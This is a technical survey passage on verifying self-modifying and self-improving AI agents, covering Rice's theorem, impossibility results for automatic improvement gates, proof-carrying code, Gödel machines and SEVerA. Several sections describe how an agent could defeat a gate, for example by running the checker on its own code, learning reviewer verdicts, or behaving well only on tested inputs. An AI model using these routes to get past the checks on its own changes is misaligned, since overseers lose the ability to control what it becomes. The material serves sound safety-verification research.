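When the second compiler first translates a jump, it doesn't yet have an address for the destination, so it writes a call to itself. If execution reaches that call, the compiler translates the destination if it hasn't already, then overwrites the call with a direct jump. The machine code therefore depends on which branches the program takes. The invariant allows for this. It requires that every jump is either a call to the compiler or a direct jump to the right place, that the compiler's table of translated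 instructions is accurate, and that the compiler is still in memory.

That last condition is relevant to the corollary in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*. Myreen proves that the compiler stays intact at every step, even though it is inside the program and not behind an outer boundary. So a program that is able to overwrite one of its parts can sometimes be proved never to do so. The corollary rules out a guarantee that covers every change such an agent might make, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular agent will never make the dangerous ones.

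Proving the second version took 2,550 lines of proof scripts, about twice the 1,231 for the first. Both also rely on 8,182 lines from earlier work, including the model of the processor. On the one task Myreen timed, finding the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000, the verified compiler took 0.13 seconds, the same as an optimised C program.

Later tools have automated some of this work. Blazy, Laporte and Pichardie built an analyser that works out memory-safety properties of machine code (*Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code*, 2016). They proved the analyser correct in Coq and ran it on several of the 2007 examples. But memory safety is a much weaker property than full correctness.

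Progress on larger programs has been slow. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026), a student competition abstract, presents a tool for proving arbitrary properties of real machine code that changes some of its own instructions. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs software while it runs. In all these examples, the prover could work out the form of the rewrites in advance. A prover can predict much less about an agent's new code when a language model writes it.

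### When the possible rewrites are known in advance

If a program can only switch among instructions from a finite list, a computer can answer some questions about all its future versions without a person having to write an invariant. Touili and Ye developed a method for doing this with malware in mind, because malware often changes its own instructions to hide what it does from virus scanners.

In one example, written in simplified machine code, a program changes the byte at address 2 from ff to 0c, which turns an instruction that stores a value into a jump. A scanner that reads only the original code therefore gets the program's possible execution paths wrong.

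Touili and Ye start from the pushdown system, a standard model of a program with procedures. It has a finite set of control points, which are places in the program, and a stack that keeps track of unfinished procedure calls. An ordinary rule moves the program to another control point and changes the top of the stack. They add rules of the form

$$p \xrightarrow{(r_1,\, r_2)} p',$$

which means that at point $p$ the program may move to $p'$, delete rule $r_1$ from its current rules and add rule $r_2$.

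All the rules that could ever be in force are listed at the start. With $m$ ordinary rules and $k$ modifying rules, there are at most $2^{m+k}$ possible sets of current rules. We can therefore build an ordinary pushdown system with a separate copy of every control point for each set, much as Reiter's fixed flowcharts contain a copy of every version. But 10 ordinary rules and 3 modifying ones allow up to 8,192 sets, and that maximum doubles with each added rule.

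Touili and Ye avoid the translation. Their algorithms work directly on the self-modifying system and find every situation it can reach, or every situation from which it could reach a given one. There may be infinitely many because the stack can grow without limit, so the algorithms describe them with a finite automaton, and this description is exact for the model.

On the smallest randomly generated systems, the direct method and the translation took about the same time, but the direct method was far faster on large ones. On the largest, with 5,050 ordinary rules and 8 modifying ones, the direct method took 23 seconds to work backwards from a set of situations, while translating the system and then applying a standard tool took 26 hours. None of the test systems had more than 10 modifying rules, so the timings don't show how the method performs on a program that changes itself extensively.

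In another test, on self-modifying versions of 13 known malicious programs, the method found that the harmful code was reachable in all 13. An analysis that ignored self-modification found it in none, which was inevitable because each program had to change itself before the harmful code could be reached. The test included no harmless programs, so it did not measure the rate of false alarms.

This method could settle the network claim for a planner that switches between two known algorithms, by determining whether any sequence of switches leads to the instruction that opens a connection. It couldn't settle whether the trip is shortest, because a finite set of control points and stack symbols can't represent arbitrary distances. Nor does it apply to an agent that can write any text it likes, because nobody can list the rules beforehand. (No automatic method can decide such questions for arbitrary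 programs, as the next section explains.)

### Verifying the generator or checking each output

A self-modifying agent contains a program that produces programs. One can prove once that everything it produces is acceptable, or check each product separately.

Myreen's compiler is an example of the first approach. The theorem covers every program in the input language that runs to completion, given enough memory, so no one has to check the machine code for a new program. The theorem guarantees a faithful translation, so if a route planner's source code finds the longest trip instead of the shortest, the machine code will too.

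The second approach is *translation validation*, in which a checker compares each piece of generated code with its source. The check has to be run every time, and it may reject correct code that it can't verify. But the generator can be arbitrarily complicated or unreliable, because the guarantee depends only on the checker.

For a self-modifying agent, the choice between proving the improver correct and checking each change it makes depends mainly on whether the improver can change. A proof about the improver covers only one program text. If the agent rewrites the improver, the proof no longer applies, and neither does the guarantee for anything the improver produces afterwards. A separate checker is unaffected. When the improver relies on a language model, there is usually no such proof to begin with, because nobody has proved that the model will write only correct code. Checking each change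 is then the realistic option, and a later section describes systems that require the agent to supply a proof with each change.

Checking a new planner's code against its specification covers every route it will ever return, while checking individual routes has to be repeated for each one. The Lean agents can rely on checking individual answers because a proof checker can confirm a finished proof regardless of how the agent found it. The planner has no equally convenient evidence that its route is the shortest.

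### When the specification is no longer enough

A proof can remain valid even if the specification stops being adequate. The proof is *valid* if it still shows that the current agent meets the specification. The specification is *adequate* if meeting it is still enough for what people need.

Suppose the new planner gets a tool for writing files so it can save its table between runs. It still never opens a network connection, and the proof about the sandbox remains valid. But if another program copies everything in the folder where the table is saved to a public website, the planner can now publish its users' addresses. It could also delete their files. Nobody had written a specification about deleting files, because the old planner could only do arithmetic and print a route.

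Fixed specifications are especially prone to this when an agent gains abilities, because people write them with the old abilities in mind. The claim about lists of up to 15 cities is a less alarming example. It remains true after the rewrite, but it doesn't cover the lists of 25 cities that users will soon start giving the planner.

*DoppelVet* (2026), a preprint, examines a related problem with checks that rely on limited evidence. If a safe update and a harmful one give the verifier the same evidence, it can't accept the first and reject the second, however carefully it reasons. In a test with ten rounds of self-updating, safety got worse at some point in 30.39 per cent of runs. A method that compares updates before the agent keeps them, instead of judging each one alone, reduced this to 0.43 per cent, and no run ended in a degraded state. These are benchmark results, so unlike a proof,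 they don't cover untested kinds of update.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), also a preprint, points out that a revised robot system may enter states or issue commands that its existing monitors and recovery routines were not designed for. For example, a monitor may have been proved to stop an arm in time at any speed up to one metre a second. If an update lets the arm move at two metres a second, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the higher speeds.

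The same preprint recommends recording, for each change, what changed, which safeguards depend on it, what has been rechecked and which hazards remain. For the planner's rewrite, the record would list the new algorithm and its need for memory, the file-writing tool, and the sandbox that blocks connections. Someone would have checked the algorithm and the sandbox. The remaining hazards would include the folder that another program publishes only if someone had thought of it.

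## What an automatic check of changes can and cannot guarantee

No automatic check can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it must handle every program an agent might write. Such a check exists if it only has to judge what a program does within a fixed time limit, but the agent can then get worse in ways that appear only after the limit. Neither result rules out proving that a particular change is safe.

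### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a given question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Behaviour here means the output a program gives for each input. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text.

The proof shows that such a program could solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program is a correct route planner. Take any program $a$ and any input $i$, and write this:

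```
1  run program a on input i, and ignore the result
2  read the list of cities and return a shortest trip
```

These two lines are a correct planner exactly when $a$ halts on $i$, because otherwise the program never reaches line 2 and never returns a route. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether $a$ halts on $i$, which no program can decide in every case. The same argument applies to visible actions. Changing line 2 to "open a network connection" shows that no checker can recognise every program that never opens one.

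A checker can be right about many programs, but for some it must make a mistake, run forever or decline to answer.

The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines which behaviours a checker can at least confirm. The checker must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can verify in finite time, but its search for that evidence has no time limit.

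| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publishes the same thing whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answers every request | No | No |

If a program opens a forbidden network connection after 5,000 steps, that step count is checkable evidence that the program is unsafe, since anyone can run it for that long and watch. A program that has behaved well for 5,000 steps may still open a connection on the next one. Many safe programs can be proved safe, but no system of checkable evidence can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones.

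One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle ran it past two million and it never performed the action. This was expected, because mathematicians had already verified the conjecture for even numbers up to $4 \times 10^{18}$.

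In general, evidence can confirm a behaviour only if a finite record of what the program did proves it, whatever the program does later. A checker can confirm that a program calls an audit routine on input 0 by running it on that input until it makes the call. The checker has no equivalent way to confirm that the program never does something, or that the program answers every possible request.

### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

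Moser and colleagues apply this limit to a gate that compares a proposed successor $q$ with the present agent $p$. They use a very simple score $J(p)$, which is 1 if program $p$ halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. They prove in Theorem 1 that no gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete for improvement in this score.

To prove it, let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. For any program number $e$, let $f(e)$ be a program that runs the gate on $e$ and then picks the output that would make the verdict wrong:

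$$\varphi_{f(e)}(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(p,e) = 1 \text{ (accept)} \\ 1 & \text{if } V(p,e) = 0 \text{ (reject)} \end{cases}$$

Here $\varphi_e(x)$ is the output of program $e$ on input $x$. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program $q$ behaves exactly like $f(q)$. In effect, $q$ can run the gate on its own text.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is better than $p$, so the gate isn't complete. One of these cases must hold, because the gate always finishes and therefore $q$ does too.

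The two outputs could be any two behaviours with different scores. For example, a route planner could run the gate on its own code, then return the shortest trips if the gate rejects it and random trips if the gate accepts it.

Rice's theorem already implies that no such gate exists, because whether a program beats a fixed program $p$ depends only on its behaviour. Moser and colleagues don't claim any new mathematical technique, but their proof adds a method for building, from any gate's code, a program on which that gate fails. They have also published a version of their three main theorems in Lean.

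An agent may be able to do something similar without the gate's code. It could learn to predict the verdict by asking the reviewer about a draft, seeing which earlier changes got through, or reading the reviewer's comments. If the designers block all these channels, the agent can no longer tailor its proposals to the gate. But Rice's theorem still applies, so the gate will be wrong about some programs that the agent might propose by chance.

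### Searching for a single improvement

Theorem 2 shows that searching a list of candidates for just one improvement also fails. This seems easier than what a gate does, because the search can skip any candidate that is hard to judge, while a gate has to judge every candidate it receives.

The searcher $S$ receives the current agent $p$ and the code of a program that generates proposals. It must return one of the proposals or report that it found no improvement. It is *sound* if every proposal it returns is better than $p$. It is *weakly complete* if it always returns a proposal when at least one is an improvement, but it need not find every improvement.

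The proof puts the self-reference in the generator, whose list of proposals begins with a program $q$ that computes what $S$ will return when given that list. If $S$ will return $q$, then $q$ outputs 0; otherwise it outputs 1. Every other proposal is a copy of $p$.

If $S$ returns $q$ or a copy of $p$, it has returned a program that is no better than $p$. If $S$ reports that it found nothing, then $q$ outputs 1 and $S$ has missed an improvement at the top of the list. Analyzing the generator's code doesn't help $S$, because the result of that analysis determines what $q$ does.

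### Randomness, secrecy, memory and people

Real gates are often less predictable than the one in Theorem 1, but randomness does not avoid the theorem's limit. A gate that flips coins might only have to accept each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and each non-improvement with probability at most 1/3. Since it always finishes, it can flip only finitely many coins on a given pair of programs. An ordinary program could then try every sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

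The 2/3 here must hold for every pair of programs. A later section covers gates that offer a weaker guarantee, controlling their error rate on tasks drawn from a known source.

Keeping the gate secret can be a useful defence because it makes it harder for an agent to construct the program that defeats it. But that program exists whether or not anyone finds it, so the gate is still not both sound and complete. The agent may also learn to predict the gate's verdicts from earlier ones.

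A gate with a memory can change its behaviour after each proposal. But for any fixed memory content $s$, it is an ordinary gate, $V_s(p,q)$, to which Theorem 1 applies. So at every moment at least one program defeats the gate, although which programs do so changes with the memory.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because they assume the whole gate is a program that always finishes. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But people don't necessarily judge changes reliably. If the reviewer always follows the automatic test's recommendation, the gate fails on the same programs as the test alone.

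### Setting limits in advance

The impossibility disappears if the score depends only on what happens within a time limit. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ halts on input 0 within $T$ steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The searcher also needs a maximum number of proposals, $B$, and a time limit for generating each one, $T_E$. It then works as follows:

1. Run $p$ for at most $T$ steps to find its score.
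2. Generate the next proposal, and skip it if this takes more than $T_E$ steps.
3. Run the proposal for at most $T$ steps, and return it if it scores higher than $p$.
4. Stop after $B$ proposals and report that there was no improvement.

By Theorem 3, this searcher always finishes and returns only proposals that raise $J_T$. If the generator produces all $B$ proposals in time and at least one of them raises $J_T$, the searcher always returns one that does. It simulates at most $T + B(T_E + T)$ steps, which is 201 million steps for 100 proposals with both time limits at a million steps.

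The limits may even differ from one agent to the next, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

The self-referring program $q$ fails here because it runs out of time. To compute the searcher's answer, $q$ has to run the searcher, which in turn runs $q$. If $q$ halted after $t \le T$ steps, those steps would have to include a simulation of all $t$ steps plus other work, which is impossible. So $q$ doesn't halt within the limit, scores 0, and is no improvement. Guessing the searcher's answer wouldn't help either, because if $q$ outputs 1 in time, the searcher reads the 1 and returns it correctly.

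The result also holds for agents that act in an environment, if the environment is a finite, fully known model with exact probabilities and each test has a fixed number of actions with a time limit for each. The searcher can then calculate the agent's expected score exactly. But if the agent can see any of ten things after each of 20 actions, there are up to $10^{20}$ histories to consider.

Checking what a program does within a time limit is possible, but it can be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do within $T$ steps must take roughly $T$ steps on some of them. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within the $T$ steps, the prediction is wrong.

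Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight checkers. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. A checker that ran it for half the limit was wrong at every limit tested, and so were the checkers that guessed from the program's text or length.

Every real computer is finite, so a checker could in principle run a program long enough to find out whether it ever does anything forbidden, but this isn't much help in practice. A program with $m$ bits of memory, counting its place in the code, has at most $2^m$ states. If it hasn't done anything forbidden within that many steps, it never will, because it has begun to repeat itself. For a program with only 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A checker can be much faster on most programs, but only if it is allowed to sometimes give up or be wrong.

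### Accepted changes that make the agent worse

An automatic check that is always right about whether a change improves the time-limited score can still approve a series of changes that each make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct such a series for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the first version solves all of them but answers each just after the time limit. Each new version answers one more task in time and gets one more task wrong.

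| Version | Right, in time | Right, but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After change 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After change 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five changes, correctly by its own score. It scores a late answer the same as a wrong one, so the score includes the gain on one task but not the loss on another. None of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate.

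Whether the agent has got worse depends on why there is a time limit. If users need a route within the hour and the limit is an hour, late answers are worthless to them and the last version is the best of the six. The losses matter if the tester chose a short limit only to keep testing cheap and users would willingly wait longer.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for each round but occasionally re-testing with a longer one. In the example, a limit long enough to include the late answers would show that the original solves ten tasks and the latest version five. The tester should therefore keep the original, to compare against and to restore if necessary. An extra test after every ten rounds, with a limit ten times as long, would at most double the time spent running the agent's versions.

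Re-testing can reveal only losses that fall within the longer limit. The same example works for any limit if the first version is slow enough. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the agent adapts to the re-test schedule.

### The claim that alignment is unverifiable

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* draws a much broader conclusion from results of this kind. It argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a sufficiently general AI, whether the AI is fixed or changing. A later version of the preprint has a narrower title that refers to the "algorithmic unverifiability of safety". The objections here are to the earlier version.

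For a fixed AI system with unlimited possible inputs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The preprint concludes that some AI systems might be safe even though no proof of their safety exists in the chosen formal system.

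According to the preprint, considering only finite machines doesn't help. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. So no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds on all possible finite hardware. The preprint accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system, but argues that this may take far too long.

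These theorems limit methods that must work in every case. Rice's theorem still allows a proof that a particular planner is correct, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem still allows a proof that a particular property holds on all finite hardware. Myreen's verified compiler, discussed in the previous section, shows that such proofs are possible even for a program that rewrites itself. Similarly, a worst-case result about running time doesn't show that a particular system is hard to check.

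The second half of the argument concerns change. As before, a rule $\Phi$ turns each version's number into the next version's number. The preprint proves that, if $\Phi$ meets certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety stays the same at the next step, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. These conditions include that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, that at least one safe program becomes unsafe, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe.

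This theorem is correct and is another application of Rice's. The preprint then concludes that even if the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. That doesn't follow, as the preprint's own example of a suitable rule shows. There, a program is "safe" if it answers every question, and the next version answers at most question 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The set in the theorem is undecidable only because no algorithm can decide whether the *present* version is safe, which the conclusion takes as known.

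For some other rules, the conclusion does hold. Suppose an agent answers every question with 0 or 1. Its next version stops answering at the first question the old version answers with 1, and answers none after it. The next version therefore answers every question only if the old one never answers 1. Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can decide, for all such agents, whether the next version answers every question, even though the original agents are certain to do so.

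The preprint also wrongly concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample is a rule under which each new version adds 1 to all the old version's answers, except that it never answers anything if the old version's answer to question 0 was 0. The rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns a program that always answers 0 into one that never answers. But an agent that starts by answering 1 to everything will next answer 2 to everything, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that every version answers every question. This proof has to work for only one agent, while the theorem is about a single method that would have to work for every program.

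Another theorem in the preprint is that an agent can evade any bounded verification scheme at every stage. Such a scheme checks the agent's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs and must accept the agent if that behaviour is correct. An agent designed around those inputs can behave well on them and badly on all others. The theorem is a fair warning about fixed tests, but it doesn't apply to formal proofs, because they cover every input.

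The preprint makes a similar argument against having one AI supervise another, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too. The argument assumes that every supervisor can modify itself, but a fixed proof checker can't.

The paper rightly warns that a new version acts unchecked for a while if it starts work before its check has finished. Keeping the old version running until the check ends avoids this but delays the switch.

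The preprint accepts that its theorem on change may not apply if the agent can make only a small, fixed set of changes, and that no general theorem can settle whether a particular system will ever become unsafe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper that argues partly from undecidability, also grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but replies that this gives no general guarantee. That is true, but someone judging one change to one agent does not need a general guarantee if they have a proof about that change.

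### Checking a restricted set of changes

A gate can give a reliable answer every time if it doesn't have to accept every safe program. Pérez-Acle describes this with three sets. $P$ contains the programs that are safe, $O$ contains those the gate is obliged to accept, and $A$ contains those it does accept. The gate does its job if

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The gate accepts every program it must accept and no unsafe ones, but it may reject other safe programs. A gate that always finishes can do this if and only if some set $A$ contains every program the gate must accept, contains no unsafe programs, and has a membership test that always finishes.

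Suppose the route planner may only switch among three algorithms that someone has already proved correct. $A$ then contains three program texts, and the gate compares the proposed text with each of them. The Linux kernel uses a more flexible check for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The next section describes gates that require the agent to supply the proof, and explains why they also miss improvements.

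A simple test can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a certain simple type and counted how many of the safe ones pass the test "contains no forbidden action anywhere". The test accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five.

Programs that depend on an unsolvable problem seem to be rare among programs written at random. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs, with 4 to 24 instructions each, and left out those whose behaviour could not be settled. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that covered only the first 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while one that covered 128 steps missed none in the whole sample.

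Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from programs designed to defeat the gate and hardly ever from ordinary ones. A self-modifying agent's proposals fall in between. The agent may not intend to defeat the gate, but its next version is always a proposal that the gate accepted, possibly by mistake. If the improver also learns from the gate's verdicts, the gate may come to misjudge its proposals far more often than it would misjudge random programs.

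## Accepting only changes that come with a proof

A gate can safely accept new programs if each comes with a proof that it has the required property. The gate only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and it never accepts a bad change as long as its axioms are true and its checker works. But it rejects every good change that nobody has proved good. For a large neural network, most of the properties people care about haven't been stated precisely enough to prove.

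### Proof-carrying code

Judging an agent's new code is much like judging software downloaded from a stranger. A digital signature shows who sent a program, but not whether it is safe to run. In his PhD thesis, George Necula proposed a stronger check called *proof-carrying code*, which his former student Adam Chlipala explains in the blog post *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* (2026). The recipient sets a specification, and the producer sends the code with a machine-readable proof that the code meets it. The recipient's checker then confirms that each step of the proof correctly applies a rule from a fixed list.

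Suppose a route planner adds up $n$ distances, stored in memory as d[0] to d[n−1]:

```
set i to 0
while i is less than n:
    add d[i] to the total, then add 1 to i
```

The specification requires that this code read no other part of the memory. The producer's proof includes the invariant that i is never negative. The checker confirms that i starts at 0, that adding 1 can't make it negative, and that the loop reads d[i] only when i is less than n. So every read is between d[0] and d[n−1]. Finding the invariant is often the hard part of such a proof, and the producer has already done it.

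Checking a proof can take far less work than finding one. If a proof has 50 steps and each could apply any of ten rules, a blind search might have to try $10^{50}$ sequences, but the checker only has to examine 50 steps.

The checker must also confirm that the proof ends with the required theorem about the exact code received. Otherwise an agent could attach a valid but irrelevant proof, such as one that 2 + 2 = 4. These checks mean the recipient doesn't have to trust the producer, so a language model can write both the code and the proof. If it makes a mistake, the checker rejects the change.

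The recipient still has to trust the checker, the specification and the axioms about how the processor behaves. If the proof is about source code, the recipient must also trust the compiler that turns that code into machine code. A *certifying compiler* avoids this by translating the proof along with the code, so the recipient can check the machine code that will run.

A sandbox needs no proof, but it uses computing time for as long as the program runs. When it detects a forbidden action, it can often only halt the program, so a user waiting for a route may not get one.

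### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an example much like the route planner. The machine receives a map of places and has until time $T$ to find a round trip through all of them. Its only reward comes at time $T$ and equals 1 divided by the length of the best trip it has found.

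The machine's state $s$ includes everything in its memory, such as a clock, the latest input and output, and the software $p$. At first, $p$ contains an ordinary problem solver, such as the old planner that tries every order, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The state also has space for a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out a rewrite, and a bit called *switchbit*, which starts at 0.

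The machine's goal is to maximise its expected future reward,

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right],$$

where $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the environment's possible reactions. Computing time matters here, because time spent searching for proofs is no longer available for earning rewards.

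The proof searcher starts with axioms about arithmetic, probability, the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, and the utility function $u$. Other axioms describe the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher. A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current state. They can also write a candidate rewrite into switchprog.
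2. After adding a line, a proof-writing program can have the machine check whether that line is a *target theorem*. This is a statement that, at some time $t_1$, running switchprog has a higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is:

$$u[s(t_1) \text{ with switchbit} = 1,\ Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \text{ with switchbit} = 0,\ Env(t_1)].$$

3. If it is, and there is still enough time before $t_1$, the machine sets switchbit to 1.
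4. Once $t_1$ has passed, the machine runs switchprog, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the planner has an hour to solve a list of 31 cities. The table method needs about 34 minutes, so switching to it is worthwhile only in the first 25 minutes or so. After that, the table wouldn't be finished before the hour ended, so the machine would do better to keep trying orders. The proof also has to show that the table, which takes up about 67 billion words, fits in the memory that the hardware axioms describe, which a human reviewer might forget to check.

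### What "optimal" leaves out

Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, provided the utility function is formally defined and the axioms are consistent. He calls a switch globally optimal if starting switchprog now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. The result follows because the searcher keeps running if the machine doesn't switch, so the utility of not switching already includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later.

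This can make target theorems hard to prove, because the proof has to take into account everything the searcher might still discover. Some changes avoid most of this difficulty. If a rewrite makes part of the searcher twice as fast and takes hardly any time, the new searcher can find whatever the old one would have found, only sooner. If a rewrite removes the searcher altogether, the machine has to prove that no later discovery would have been worth waiting for. The proof must also cover all the changes that the new version will go on to make. (A later section discusses whether an agent can trust its successor's proofs.)

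Consistency means only that the axioms don't contradict each other, which doesn't guarantee a good result in the real world. Suppose the planner's device has 50 billion words of memory, but the axioms put it at 100 billion. The machine could correctly prove from these axioms that the table for 31 cities fits, switch to the new method, and run out of memory. Schmidhuber suggests using probabilities to allow for faulty hardware, but those would also come from the axioms and could be wrong.

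What counts as optimal also depends on the machine's own proof searcher. If a poor searcher would need centuries to find a much better program, switching to a slightly better one now can be optimal.

The initial search is likely to be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving more to shorter ones. If there are $K$ possible instructions, a program of $l$ instructions gets a share of about $K^{-l}$. Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would, but the constant can be huge. With 50 possible instructions and a useful program 20 instructions long, the constant is about $50^{20}$, or $10^{34}$. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years for each step of that program. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one,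 but it has to use the slow one to find the required proof.

Supplying useful theorems at the start would shorten the search, but Schmidhuber does not specify which ones. More than twenty years after he proposed the design, no full implementation is known. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after his design, uses tests instead of proofs.

### Improvements without proofs

Even with unlimited time, an agent that accepts only changes with proofs would miss infinitely many real improvements. Suppose the old planner sometimes opens a network connection, and any version that never does so counts as an improvement. A program can list all the *provable* improvements by generating every possible text, checking whether each is a valid proof that some change is an improvement, and printing that change if it is.

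No program can list all the *true* improvements. The previous section described a program that runs any program $a$ on an input $i$ and then opens a connection, so it is safe exactly when $a$ never halts on $i$. If a program could list them all, we could run $a$ on $i$ while checking the list for this program. Either $a$ would halt or the program would eventually appear on the list, which would solve the halting problem.

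The provable improvements therefore differ from the real ones. If the axioms are true, every provable improvement is real, so the gate is sound, but infinitely many real improvements have no proof. If only finitely many lacked a proof, a program could print those first and then the provable ones, which would give a complete list of the real improvements, and no program can produce one. Stronger axioms let the gate accept more changes, but it still misses infinitely many if the axioms are true and a program can list them.

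Under some scores, every improvement on some agents has a proof. For example, Moser and colleagues use a score that is 1 only for programs that halt and output 1. If the gate can prove that the old agent scores 0, the record of a better agent's run completes the proof of improvement. But some old agents score 0 because they run forever, and no proof system can confirm this for all of them if its axioms are true and a program can list them. Infinitely many improvements therefore have no proof.

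A limit on the length of proofs makes the gate miss more improvements. A sound gate that searches all proofs up to some length has to reject the self-referring program from the previous section, even though that program is an improvement. The record of the program's run can serve as a proof, but it is longer than the limit. A gate with a higher limit could accept the program, but it would have to reject another improvement for the same reason.

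Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore gains it can't prove, but replies that humans can't do much without a proof either. That is true if they insist on certainty, but people often adopt changes because they did well in tests, as do most systems in this field. He also points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. This makes unprovable improvements less of a worry in practice, but the machine may still lack the time to find the proofs that exist.

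### Proofs that survive retraining

A proof about a neural network's behaviour may no longer apply once training changes its parameters. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, March 2026, preprint) avoids this problem by proving properties of the code around the network. A language model called the planner writes agent programs that call other models, and these programs must meet a formal specification whatever parameters those models have.

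The planner has to wrap each model call in a *guard*, made up of a contract for the output, a program that builds the prompt, and a fallback program that uses no model. When the agent runs, the guard calls the model and checks its answer against the contract. If the answer fails, the guard tries again, up to five times in the experiments. If every answer fails, it returns the fallback's answer. The system has already proved that the fallback meets the contract, so the guarded call always does too.

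Each round of the search has three stages:

1. In the search stage, the planner writes the guards and an agent program in a restricted form of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
2. In the verification stage, the system checks the fallbacks and then tries to prove that the whole program meets the specification, using only the contracts of the guarded calls. If this fails, the planner gets the error message and tries again.
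3. In the learning stage, the system trains the models to do the task better and to satisfy their contracts more often, so that the agent needs the fallback less.

After ten rounds, the system returns the verified agent that did best on the training data. The revised text of *SEVerA* (2026) puts guard design into a separate first stage.

One example shows why training can't break the proof. The task is to recover an unknown formula from noisy data. The specification requires $f(x) \ge x^{0.8}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and $f(x) \ge \sqrt{x}$ for larger $x$. The planner first proposes $f(x) = ax + b$, with small neural networks choosing $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects this, since $a$ and $b$ could both be 0. The planner then proposes

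$$f(x) = a x^d, \qquad 1 \le a \le 1.5, \quad 0.5 \le d \le 0.8.$$

For $x$ between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so $x^d \ge x^{0.8}$. The reverse is true for larger $x$, so $x^d \ge \sqrt{x}$. Multiplying $x^d$ by $a$, which is at least 1, keeps both inequalities true. The guards keep $a$ and $d$ within their limits, so the inequalities hold whatever values training produces. Training gives $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, very close to the true formula, $\sqrt{1.23x}$.

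Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of task, each with a property to prove and a goal to optimise:

| Task | Proved for every valid input | Only optimised |
|---|---|---|
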